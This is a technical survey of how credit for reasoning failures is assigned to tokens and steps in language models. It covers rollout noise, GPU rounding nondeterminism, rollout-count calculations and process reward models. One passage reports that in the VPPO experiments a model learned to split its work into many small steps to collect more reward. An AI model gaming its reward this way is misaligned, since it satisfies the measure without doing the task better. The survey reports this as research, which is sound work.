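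The best and worst candidate tokens differed by 7.3 percentage points on average. Much of that gap could be noise, since five equally good tokens with a true value of 0.5 would show an average gap of about 10 points. To check, Yang and colleagues simulated equally good candidates with the same success rates as the real ones. The real candidates varied more in all 5,000 simulations, so some of the differences are not noise. But they are probably small, even though the choice of token should matter most at these points.

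A token's probability barely predicted its value. Ranking pairs of candidates by probability gave an AUC of 50.9%, where chance is 50%. Less probable tokens are therefore not generally bad choices, at least at uncertain points. The ones Ko and colleagues flagged look bad because the researchers selected them for their drops in success probability.

The best probe ordered 58.7% of pairs correctly for Qwen3-1.7B, and similar probes reached about 62% for two models with 8 billion parameters. These scores are probably slightly too high, because they cover only pairs whose measured success rates differed by at least 8 points and are the best from many combinations of layer and probe size. Ranking a token against its alternatives is close to measuring its advantage, which is what we need to assign blame. But a probe that orders only about three in five pairs correctly, even when their success rates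 clearly differ, can't reliably pick out one bad token among thousands.

Yang and colleagues then used a probe to choose the next token at up to 64 uncertain points per solution. Success rose by 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 8.3), from 50.2% to 54.5%. Choosing at random among the plausible tokens gave 51.8%. The probe's 2.7-point lead over random choice had an interval of −0.8 to 6.2, so it isn't clear that the probe's information caused the gain.

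Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tried to locate failures directly. They divided solutions by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters into steps of at least 400 tokens. In each failed solution, they looked for the first step after which the measured success rate never rose above 0.1. This definition excludes temporary drops like the ones before "But wait", but it requires knowing how the rest of the solution went. More than half of the failed solutions had no such step, mostly because the success rate never exceeded 0.1, even at the start.

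For the rest, they compared their probes with a rule that uses only the solution's length. These steps usually come late, with a median position 70% to 75% of the way through, so the rule always picks the step at the same fraction of the length. A prediction within two steps counted as correct. For the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step didn't beat the length rule in any of 10 runs, even though it had access to activations from the whole solution. Averaging five probes beat the rule in one of two training setups. For the larger model, the only probe tested did worse than the rule every time.

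Subhnil and colleagues suspect that noisy labels are the main reason. They used only 4 to 16 rollouts at each point they measured, usually every second step. With 8 rollouts, a point with a true success probability of 0.2 will show no successes about 17% of the time. The labeled step can therefore be too early, and a probe that found the right step could be marked wrong.

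## When credit for a single token is mostly noise

A value drop compares a token with what the model would have written there on average. Researchers also measure credit by swapping the token for one particular alternative. They cut the output just before the token, let the model continue several times from each version, and compare the results:

credit = success rate with the original token − success rate with the alternative

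The two measures are closely related. Suppose the model has only two plausible tokens at some point and picks the harmful one with probability p. The value just before the token is a weighted average of the two success rates, so

value drop = (1 − p) × (success rate with the alternative − success rate with the harmful token)

If the model picks the harmful token 60% of the time and swapping it out raises the success rate by 0.25, the value drop at that token is only 0.10. If the model picks it 99% of the time, the drop is 0.0025. A swap can therefore reveal a mistake the model makes almost every time, even when the value drop is too small to show it, as long as the experimenter knows which alternative to try.

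Both measures depend on sampled continuations, and they can explain a single failure only if repeating the measurement gives the same result. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, found that token credit often changes between repeats even when only the rounding differs.

### How rounding changes the text

While a model writes, it caches intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. To continue from the middle of an output, an experimenter can resume from this cache, or discard it and feed the partial text back in as a new prompt. Published studies of token credit generally re-feed the text.

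The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while adding 0.1 to the difference 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0.1. The software that runs a model on a GPU sets the order based partly on how many requests it is processing together, and the order can also depend on whether the model is reading a long text at once or adding one token at a time.

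These differences are usually too small to notice, but they matter when two candidates for the next token are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The model always wrote its most likely token, so the two texts diverged from there. Across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters produced diverging texts for over 90% of MATH500 problems in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, and for 2.2% with 32-bit numbers.

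Random sampling is sensitive too. The software uses the token probabilities to turn a random number into a token, so a slight shift in the probabilities can turn the same number into a different token.

### The same measurement three times

Matteson sampled eight solutions to each of a set of GSM8K problems and picked out tokens where the model's top two options were close in probability, with the first less than 2.7 times as likely as the second. He measured each token's credit three times with the same random numbers. The first two times, he resumed from the saved cache. The third time, he cleared the cache and re-fed the text.

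The second pass shows how much the estimates change in an identical repeat, and the third shows how much re-feeding adds to that change. Two passes disagree about a token unless its credit is positive in both, negative in both or zero in both. Matteson left out tokens whose credit was zero in all three passes.

The table compares the later passes with the first. For the overlap columns, a token counts as important in a pass if its credit is at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. Overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of tokens important in both passes divided by the number important in at least one.

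| Model and continuations per version | Repeat disagreed | Re-fed text disagreed | Overlap, repeat | Overlap, re-fed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | 15.1% | 33.8% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 | 10.4% | 35.7% | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 | 23.0% | 36.8% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1, always the most likely token | 13.8% | 40.2% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO, 4 | 9.1% | 35.4% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
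| Phi-4-mini, 4 | 20.8% | 48.6% | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4, batch-invariant kernels | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Identical repeats disagreed on 9% to 23% of these tokens, and re-feeding added another 14 to 28 percentage points. Part of that increase comes from tokens that had zero credit in both cached passes and were counted only because re-feeding changed their credit. When Matteson counted only tokens with nonzero credit in the first pass, re-feeding added 7 to 21 points.

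In most of the disagreements, credit was zero in one measurement and nonzero in the other. With four continuations per version, credit can only be a multiple of 0.25, so a single continuation that changes from right to wrong can move it from 0.25 to 0. Credit switched between positive and negative in 0.5% to 6.2% of the comparisons after re-feeding and in 0% to 5.9% of those between repeats.

Small changes still alter the list of important tokens. At an overlap of 0.68, two lists of equal length share about 81% of their tokens, and at 0.34 they share about half. For every token on only one list, at least one of its two estimates was within one continuation of the cutoff.

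The last row of the table shows the cause. Those passes used batch-invariant kernels, low-level GPU routines that add numbers in the same order however many requests the GPU is handling, and all three gave identical credit for all 395 tokens tested. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a Qwen3 model that always wrote its most likely token gave 80 different answers to 1,000 copies of one prompt. With batch-invariant kernels, it gave the same answer every time. In a separate speed test, the kernels raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

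Matteson's rates come from one set of grade-school problems, three small models, and tokens chosen because the model was nearly undecided, so they don't apply to tokens in general. He ran the re-fed pass only once, so we don't know how much it would disagree with an exact repeat. Re-feeding also changed which requests the GPU processed together, and the audit doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of rebuilding the cache.

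Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, isolated the effect of rebuilding the cache by keeping the batches the same, which made identical repeats agree exactly. The test used 200 graduate-level science questions and a model with 14 billion parameters that always chose the most likely token. Rebuilding the cache from the same text changed 166 of the 200 continuations and 49 of the answers. Twenty answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but these changes nearly canceled out, leaving totals of 93 and 95 correct. With 32-bit numbers, no continuation changed. When Lorup swapped the two caches, all 67 diverging continuations tested, across two versions of the model, followed the cache they received.

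Lorup started this work after an earlier analysis had linked a lack of improvement in training to one stage of the model's reasoning. That analysis relied on feeding text back into the model, but this did not reproduce what the model had originally done, so the analysis no longer supported that conclusion.

Batch-invariant kernels don't solve the problem everywhere. When Lorup tried the experimental batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a popular program for running models, 3 of 10 prompts still produced different text when run alone than when run in pairs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that such kernels can also give different results on different types of GPU. Zhang therefore advises researchers to describe how they restored the model's state and report how much identical repeats differ. That check is cheap, as Matteson's experiments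 cost less than $10 in GPU time.

### Exact repeats can agree on a wrong answer

Fixing the rounding makes a measurement repeatable but not necessarily accurate. All of Matteson's passes used the same random numbers, so with batch-invariant kernels they drew the same continuations. With different random numbers, they would have drawn other continuations and often given a different credit.

This sampling noise can be much larger than the numerical noise. Suppose the model succeeds half the time with either token, so the swap has no effect. With four continuations of each version, two independent measurements would disagree 66% of the time about whether the credit is positive, zero or negative, and would have opposite signs 26% of the time. About 29% of such tokens would reach the cutoff of 0.5 and count as important.

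All four continuations with the original token would fail and all four with the alternative would succeed in 1 case in 256. A failed solution with 1,000 harmless tokens would therefore contain about four that seem, by chance, to account for the whole failure. With batch-invariant kernels, rerunning the test would produce the same four every time.

Sampling noise probably also explains why tiny rounding differences have such large effects. Once rounding changes one token in a continuation, the rest is effectively a new sample. The model's true chance of success has hardly moved, but the credit estimate depends on so few samples that replacing one can change its sign. Matteson's results fit this explanation, since re-feeding changed the average credit in the main runs by only −0.011 (95% confidence interval −0.029 to 0.006).

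If this is right, more rollouts should reduce both kinds of noise. Yuan and colleagues found some evidence of this on AIME 2024. For one model, the standard deviation of accuracy across hardware settings was 1.7 percentage points when they averaged 16 runs and 0.4 points when they averaged 64.

### How many rollouts one token needs

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives the variance of a success rate measured from n independent rollouts as V(1 − V)/n, which is largest when V is 0.5. From this we can work out how many rollouts it takes to detect a drop of size d from V₁ to V₂:

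n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (V₁(1 − V₁) + V₂(1 − V₂)) / d²

The 1.645 sets the false alarm rate to 5% in a one-sided test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. When the success rate is near 0.5, the formula simplifies to about 3.09/d². Detecting a drop of 0.1 takes about 310 rollouts at each of the two positions, and detecting a drop of 0.01 takes about 31,000. Detecting the drop from 0.55 to 0.15 at step 3 of the divisor problem would take only about 15.

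Ko and colleagues used 64 rollouts per position, which would detect a true drop of 0.1 near 0.5 only about 30% of the time, even without the extra 0.1 in their cliff threshold.

These figures are for a single token chosen in advance. Someone searching a failed solution of 1,000 tokens would get about 50 false alarms at the 5% level. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the threshold has to rise from 1.645 to 3.89, and detecting a drop of 0.1 then takes about 1,120 rollouts at every position. If each rollout averages 500 tokens, searching one solution requires generating about 560 million tokens.

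### Why training tolerates the noise

Training can use credit that is far too noisy to explain an individual output, because each update adds up small adjustments from many tokens, weighted by their credit. In *OPPO*, Li and colleagues state that the update is correct on average if the credit estimates are unbiased.

With four continuations of each version and success rates near 0.5, the error in one token's credit has a standard deviation of about 0.35. Averaging over 10,000 tokens with independent errors reduces this to 0.0035. But an explanation of one failure depends on the credit of a few particular tokens, and the standard deviation for each of those is still about 0.35. Picking the token with the largest credit increases the error further, as it did with cliffs.

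Averaging reduces random errors, which is how Kazemnejad and colleagues, with only nine rollouts per step, could train better models than PPO did. But it doesn't remove consistent errors. If a method gives every division step too little credit, more data will only teach the model to avoid division.

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show that training needs little information about where an error is. They use a process reward model only to predict the first error in each failed solution, which they take to be the first step that scores below 0.8. GRPO gives every token of a failed solution the same negative credit. Their method, VPPO, instead starts with a credit of 1 for a correct solution, 0.5 for the part of a failed solution before the predicted error, and 0 for the rest. It then subtracts the average credit over all attempts at the problem. If that average is 0.4,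 the part before the error gets 0.1 and the rest gets −0.4. For one of the three models, they also keep the credit before the error from going below zero.

| Model | GRPO | PRM scores added to the reward | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

The table gives average accuracy on eight math benchmarks. Using the PRM's scores directly as part of the reward led to lower accuracy than ignoring the PRM, while using the PRM only to place one boundary per solution improved accuracy.

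The boundary doesn't have to be exact. When Liu and colleagues rewarded everything before the predicted error, the model learned to split its work into many small steps to collect more reward. They got better results by ending the rewarded part earlier, by as many tokens as the question contained. Since training worked better with the boundary deliberately moved, successful training doesn't show that the predicted errors were in the right places.

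They also tested whether the correct openings of failed solutions were useful. On 8 of 30 AIME 2025 problems, the model failed all 32 initial attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from their correct openings. This is weak evidence that the openings helped, because 32 continuations from each of up to 32 openings gave the model as many as 1,024 more tries. A model with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would fail 32 in a row 85% of the time, and would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024.

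He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, looked for useful token signals in agents. Their agents write some reasoning and then a short action, such as a move in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In Sokoban, actions make up about 4% of the text. They measured each token's "energy", −log Σ exp(z), where z is the score a fixed reference model gives each possible next token. Higher energy usually means the reference model is less certain. But adding a constant to every score changes the energy without changing the probabilities, so energy isn't purely a measure of uncertainty.

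Across puzzles, the average energy of action tokens had a correlation of 0.537 with how much the final reward varied between attempts. For reasoning tokens, the correlation was about zero. The energy of action tokens therefore helps identify puzzles with unpredictable outcomes, but not the token that decided a particular attempt. The near-zero correlation also doesn't show that the reasoning was unimportant. Averaging over nearly 200 reasoning tokens could hide a few decisive ones, and an action token may only record a choice already made during the reasoning.

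He and colleagues then gave reasoning tokens less weight in training and gave high-energy action tokens more. With PPO, success rose from 26.2% to 37.5% on Sokoban for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 16.2% to 81.4% on small Sudoku puzzles for a 0.5-billion-parameter model. But when they gave reasoning tokens no weight, training on an online shopping task eventually collapsed, so the model did need to learn something from those tokens.

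### When one token's credit is informative

How much a single token can matter depends on how many others also affect the outcome. *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) shows that when the model's own choices are the only source of randomness, the variance of the final reward equals the sum of the expected squared advantages of all the tokens. For a model that succeeds half the time, this sum is 0.25. If it is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, the typical advantage is 0.016, and detecting a drop of that size takes about 12,000 rollouts per position. If five tokens account for the whole sum, the typical advantage is 0.22, and about 60 rollouts per position are enough.

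Some evidence suggests that decisive choices are concentrated in this way. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that the minority of tokens where the model is most uncertain account for nearly all the improvement from reinforcement learning. This result is about training, so it doesn't measure how much any one of those tokens changed the chance of success.

Li also gives a quick way to rule tokens out. The variance of the advantage at any position can't exceed 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible next tokens, and computing this limit takes no rollouts. When the model is 99% sure of its next token, the limit is about 0.02. The models that Ko and colleagues tested were at least this sure of most tokens. A high limit doesn't show that a token mattered, because the model may only be unsure which of two equivalent phrasings to use.

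The model also has to be able to solve the problem sometimes, since a value near zero can't drop far. The effect of swapping a token is also hard to measure on problems the model rarely solves. If the better token leads to success 1% of the time, 64 rollouts from it will all fail just over half the time, and it will look no better than a token that never leads to success.

Grouping tokens into steps reduces the number of comparisons and usually makes the differences larger. *ForkGRPO* (2026) tested this on GSM8K with a diffusion language model, which fills in text in parallel rather than strictly from left to right. With 2 rollouts per point, the estimated direction of change across a segment matched a 32-rollout reference 74.4% of the time. With 8, it matched 92.3% of the time. These rates are probably too high because the smaller samples were drawn from the same 32 rollouts used for the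 reference.

Very small samples are a problem even when estimating credit for whole actions. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) studies an agent that repairs computer networks. The researchers ran four rollouts from the states before and after each of 102 selected actions, and for 75 of those actions the estimated change in the chance of success was exactly zero. Four rollouts are too few to distinguish an action that did nothing from one with a modest effect.

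With enough rollouts, grouping tokens into steps saves a lot of computation. Dividing the 1,000-token solution into 20 steps leaves 20 comparisons instead of 1,000, so the test can be less strict. Detecting a drop of 0.1 then takes about 670 rollouts at each boundary, or roughly 7 million generated tokens instead of 560 million. This would narrow the drop to a step of about 50 tokens, and finding the token within it would take another round of rollouts.

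## Process reward models trained on different kinds of label

Process reward models score whole steps and don't need rollouts once trained. Training one requires a label for every step, which developers get from people, rollouts or another language model. The source of the labels largely determines whether the model's scores track first errors or the chance of success.

### How developers label steps

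PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, contains human labels for solutions to MATH problems. Annotators marked steps as positive, neutral or negative. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that the annotators stopped at the first error, so the dataset has few labels for what a model writes after a mistake.

The Math-Shepherd dataset instead bases each label on rollouts from the end of the step. Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, used this method with eight rollouts per step. A hard label marks the step correct if any of the eight succeeds, and a soft label is the share that succeed.

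A soft label is a rough measurement of the value, while a hard label shows only whether the value is clearly above zero. In the divisor problem, the value after the false factorization in step 2 is still 0.55. All eight rollouts from there would fail only 0.2% of the time, so the step would almost always get the hard label "correct". The first "wrong" label would fall on step 3 in 27% of cases, step 4 in 20%, step 5 in 35% and step 6 in 18%. Like the critical tokens of Lin and colleagues, hard labels tend to mark the end of a decline in value.

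Developers can also have a language model judge each step of the solution by the same criteria a human annotator would use, but the model's mistakes then go into the training data.

### Scoring the search for a first error

Zheng and colleagues' test set, ProcessBench, contains 3,400 solutions generated by twelve Qwen and Llama models. For each solution, the system under test must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. A PRM's answer is usually taken to be the first step whose score falls below a cutoff.

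Let a be the share of flawed solutions for which the system names exactly the labeled step, and b the share of error-free solutions for which it reports no error. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A system that approves everything scores 100% on b but 0% on a, so its F1 is 0%. If a is 30% and b is 86%, F1 is about 44%, while the ordinary average is 58%. A prediction that is one step away from the label counts as wrong.

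In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues used ProcessBench to compare PRMs trained from the same 7-billion-parameter math model on different kinds of label. They also had each PRM choose the best of eight sampled solutions and averaged the accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Samples | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
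| Rollouts (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge (same solutions as the row above) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Models trained on human labels had the best average F1 and used the least data. On GSM8K, however, the Qwen team's rollout labels did better than human ones. This fits the early finding that outcome models agreed with step labels on that dataset, where a false step usually leads to a wrong answer.

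Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results on harder problems to rollouts that recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one. The PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollouts reported an error in 9% of the error-free solutions in GSM8K and 46% of those in Omni-MATH. A forecast of success would also produce more of these false reports on harder problems.

The same explanation fits the Math-Shepherd version less well. On Omni-MATH, it accepted 95% of the error-free solutions but located only 4% of the errors, so its main fault was accepting incorrect steps.

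The rollouts and the judge labeled the same solutions, so comparing them gives the cleanest result in the table: the judge's labels raised the score by 6.4 points. The human labels cover different solutions, so the larger gap of 16.4 points reflects more than the type of label. ProcessBench also uses human labels as its answer key, so even a model that perfectly predicted success would lose points.

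### Why choosing answers favors different labels

When the PRMs were used to choose the best of eight answers, the order of the last three rows reversed, and Math-Shepherd again came last. The reversal is weak evidence by itself, because the PRM trained on human labels and the one trained on the Qwen team's rollouts differ by only one percentage point, and about two thirds of that gap comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math. A majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of the four PRMs.

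The two tests can still be expected to disagree, because the best-of-eight test checks only the final answer. A PRM loses points on that test for rejecting a right answer reached through bad reasoning, but ProcessBench rewards it for finding the bad step. Among the 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer and a false step, the PRM trained on human labels located the error in 28.2% and the Math-Shepherd version in 1.2%. A good estimate of the chance that the final answer will be right would often stay high on these solutions.

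Later results show that the best-of-eight test depends little on finding errors. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) ran the test with ten PRMs on three benchmarks. All ten scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, even though one had an average F1 of 26.6 on ProcessBench and another had 73.5.

### Low scores on the final step

Zhang and colleagues also found that four open PRMs, including one trained on Math-Shepherd labels, each gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. They conclude that these PRMs had shifted from evaluating steps to evaluating answers.

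A forecast of a failed solution normally ends with low scores, because the true value reaches zero by the last step at the latest. In a forecast, the sign to look for is therefore the largest drop, which marks the step that triggered the failure. Looking for the lowest score makes sense only if each score measures whether that step is correct. On a successful solution, a good forecast should end at its highest point, so a minimum at the last step would be a mistake whether the scores are forecasts or measures of step correctness.

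The best way to turn step scores into one score for the solution also depended on the labels. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on rollouts chose answers best using only the last step's score, while those trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or minimum of all the scores. Multiplying the scores from rollout-trained PRMs makes little sense because they are forecasts, and the forecast at step 5 already reflects steps 1 to 4.

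### Keeping the labels that agree

To get cleaner data, Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was. This consensus filtering removed about 60% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

The released PRMs were trained on 1.5 million samples kept from an initial 3 million. The 7-billion-parameter version reached an average F1 of 73.5, and the 72-billion-parameter version reached 78.3. These PRMs also gave their lowest score to the final step much less often.

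Hard and soft labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterward. Requiring more than one successful rollout before labeling a step correct made the PRM worse. A stricter requirement marks more correct steps as wrong on difficult problems.

Besides removing noise, the filter probably leaves the data with too few mistakes from which a model often recovers, which are the cases where the first error and the failure trigger differ. A judge and a set of rollouts are most likely to agree when the false step also ends the model's chance of success. The failed divisor attempt would almost always be filtered out, because the judge would mark step 2 and the rollouts would point to a later step.

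### Too much credit for wrong steps

Even the filtered PRMs rate many wrong steps as correct. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM on PRMBench, a set of solutions with inserted errors. The PRM correctly classified 95.4% of the correct steps but only 30.7% of the wrong ones, a pattern they call "overcredit bias".

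They trace the bias toward approving steps partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of solutions are entirely correct. A model that learns to label each step separately can therefore do fairly well by approving anything plausible. Not every PRM they compared has this bias. GenPRM-7B flagged 73.9% of wrong steps and approved only 52.3% of correct ones.

Their method, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps after the same partial solution. If r₊ is the score of the correct step and r₋ that of the wrong one, the loss is

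−log σ(r₊ − r₋)

where σ converts a number to a probability. The loss depends only on the difference, so approving both steps brings no benefit. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get roughly 220,000, Agrawal and colleagues also used later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. These may be true statements that come too early, so the PRM learns to penalize gaps in the reasoning as well as falsehoods.

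On PRMBench, PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps approved from 69.3% to 47.1%, but it also reduced the share of correct steps approved from 95.4% to 87.3%. Agrawal and colleagues consider this a good trade-off for choosing among many answers. They prove that false approvals cap the accuracy of the chosen answer no matter how many samples are drawn, while false rejections only increase the number of samples needed.

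Finding the first error requires both rates to be low. Suppose the PRMBench rates applied independently at every step. If the first error were at step 2, the original PRM would find it 29% of the time and PRISM 46%. If it were at step 8, the original would find it 22% of the time and PRISM 20%, because PRISM would often have raised a false alarm on an earlier step.

### Finding errors from final answers

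Human step labels are expensive, and rollout labels measure something else. Several 2026 methods try to locate errors with little or no step labeling. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, go furthest with final answers. They assume that a solution fails if and only if it contains an error. Their PRM gives each partial solution a probability pₜ of containing one, and training compares a weighted average of these probabilities with the final result:

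p̂ = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σ exp(pⱼ/α)

A small α puts most of the weight on the partial solution most likely to contain an error. Taking the highest probability instead didn't work, because the complete solution contains all the evidence about the final answer. The PRM learned to make meaningful predictions only at the last step and so became an outcome reward model.

The weighted version did much better. Jia and colleagues trained it on the Math-Shepherd solutions using only their final answers, not their step labels. Its average F1 was 40.2, compared with 27.8 for the same base model trained on the rollout labels in the usual way.

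The proof that this kind of training can recover the true step labels has two conditions, one of which is that no correct partial solution appears overwhelmingly more often in failed solutions than in successful ones. This condition is harder to meet on hard problems, because a correct opening that nearly always leads to failure looks like an error if final answers are the only evidence.

The other condition is that α is small enough, but the main experiments used an α of 1. Suppose a five-step solution has its first error at step 4 and the PRM correctly outputs 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The weighted average is only 0.64, so the PRM could lower its loss on this solution by flagging correct steps too. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off. They chose α by its F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench, so human step labels did play a small role.

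In another experiment, their method nearly matched a PRM trained on every step label in PRM800K. But for that experiment, they counted a solution as wrong if annotators had marked any of its steps wrong. Checking only the final answer would miss solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, connect steps to the final answer through conditional probabilities. Their PRM estimates hₜ, the probability that step t makes success impossible, given that it was still possible before. The chance that the whole solution succeeds is then

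S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each step has its own share of the result. As with value drops, the shares always add up correctly, whichever steps get the blame. To constrain the shares, training also uses the position of the first wrong step, taken from Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. Without those positions, accuracy in choosing among 128 solutions fell from 56.6% to 38.2%, and with a tenth of the positions it was 47.6%. The experiment tests how well the model chooses answers, not how well it locates errors, but it shows that this model needed more than final-answer labels.

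### Allowing for recovery

The methods of Jia and colleagues and of *Linking Process to Outcome* treat a solution as permanently wrong after its first error. Gan and colleagues let it recover. Their PRM estimates the probability vₜ that the reasoning has no unresolved error after step t. It also estimates a "break" probability bₜ that the step spoils valid reasoning and a "repair" probability rₜ that it fixes invalid reasoning. These give

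vₜ = vₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁)rₜ

For example, if v is 0.95 and the next step has a break probability of 0.80, v falls to 0.19. If the step after that has a repair probability of 0.70 and a break probability of 0.05, v rises to 0.75.

Human labels train v at the steps that have them, and final answers train it at the end. Because each v depends on the one before, the final answer also affects the estimates at earlier steps. The PRM reached an average F1 of 65.8 with both kinds of label, compared with 58.3 with human labels alone and 56.2 with final answers alone. But final answers alone were almost as good as both for choosing among sampled solutions (74.2% against 74.4%), so the human labels mattered mainly for locating errors.

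An F1 of 56.2 is high for a PRM trained without step labels, but its final-answer labels came from a dataset that had been filtered with a language-model judge to keep only high-confidence examples. This filtering removes some of the solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the rollout labels. A judge reads each successful rollout to check whether the model succeeded by explicitly correcting the step being tested. If it did, the rollout counts as a failure for that step.

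In the divisor problem, the model succeeds 55% of the time after the false factorization in step 2, but 52 of those percentage points come from rollouts in which it notices and corrects the factors. Counting these rollouts as failures lowers the success rate to 3%. Eight rollouts would then give step 2 a "wrong" label 78% of the time instead of 0.2%. This moves the label from the failure trigger toward the first error, because the label no longer measures the model's real chance of success.

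The correction does not fix the labels of correct steps that the model fails to build on. Xie and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which the PRM rescores the training steps. Where its score differs from the label by more than a set amount, the score becomes the new label, and training starts again. Average F1 rose from 30.4 with ordinary rollout labels to 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after relabeling. Even after correction, at most 71% of the labels agreed with human labels from PRM800K across the models that Xie and colleagues tested.

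Gadetsky and colleagues train a PRM without step labels or final answers. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and measure the probability that a language model assigns to those signs. This gives each possible position of the first error a score. They score several solutions together so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones, and they train the PRM to choose the positions with the highest joint scores.

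Gadetsky and colleagues' PRM averaged 48.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for the same 14-billion-parameter model scoring each solution separately. They acknowledge that the best supervised PRMs are still better at locating errors.

| Training signal | Base model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd rollout labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 |
| Final answers, weakest link | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.2 |
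| No labels, joint scoring | Qwen2.5-14B | 48.4 |
| Final answers filtered by a judge, break and repair | Qwen3-4B | 56.2 |
| Rollouts corrected by a judge, then relabeled | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.4 |
| Part of PRM800K plus filtered final answers, break and repair | Qwen3-4B | 65.8 |
| Rollouts and judge in agreement | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 73.5 |

The methods use different base models and amounts of data, so small gaps in this table mean little. The results support only part of the claim that better training can recover error locations from outcomes alone. Final answers contain some information about where errors are, and weakest-link training extracts more of it than training on ordinary rollout labels does. But every method that scores above 50 also uses judgments about the reasoning itself, from people or from another language model. The unsupervised PRM's results suggest that much of what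 a PRM needs to find an error is mathematical knowledge its base model already has.

### Language models as judges

If that knowledge is already in the model, a developer can skip the PRM and ask a strong model to find the mistake. In the Qwen team's tests, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench as a judge, compared with 78.3 for the best PRM. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 61.9. A judge has the advantage of seeing the whole solution, so it can use a contradiction in step 9 to find the mistake in step 4. A PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point.

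ProcessBench has become an easy test for the strongest models, partly because its solutions came from much weaker ones. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which require a proof or another open-ended answer. Human experts labeled all 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it was false, lacked adequate support or relied on an earlier mistake.

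| Model | Is the whole solution correct? | Where is the first error? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 37.3 |

Both columns give the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. All five models were much better at recognizing a flawed solution than at finding its first flaw. The Qwen PRM had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, which also tests finding the first flaw. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker models failed mainly because they marked nearly every step as correct, another case of overcredit bias.

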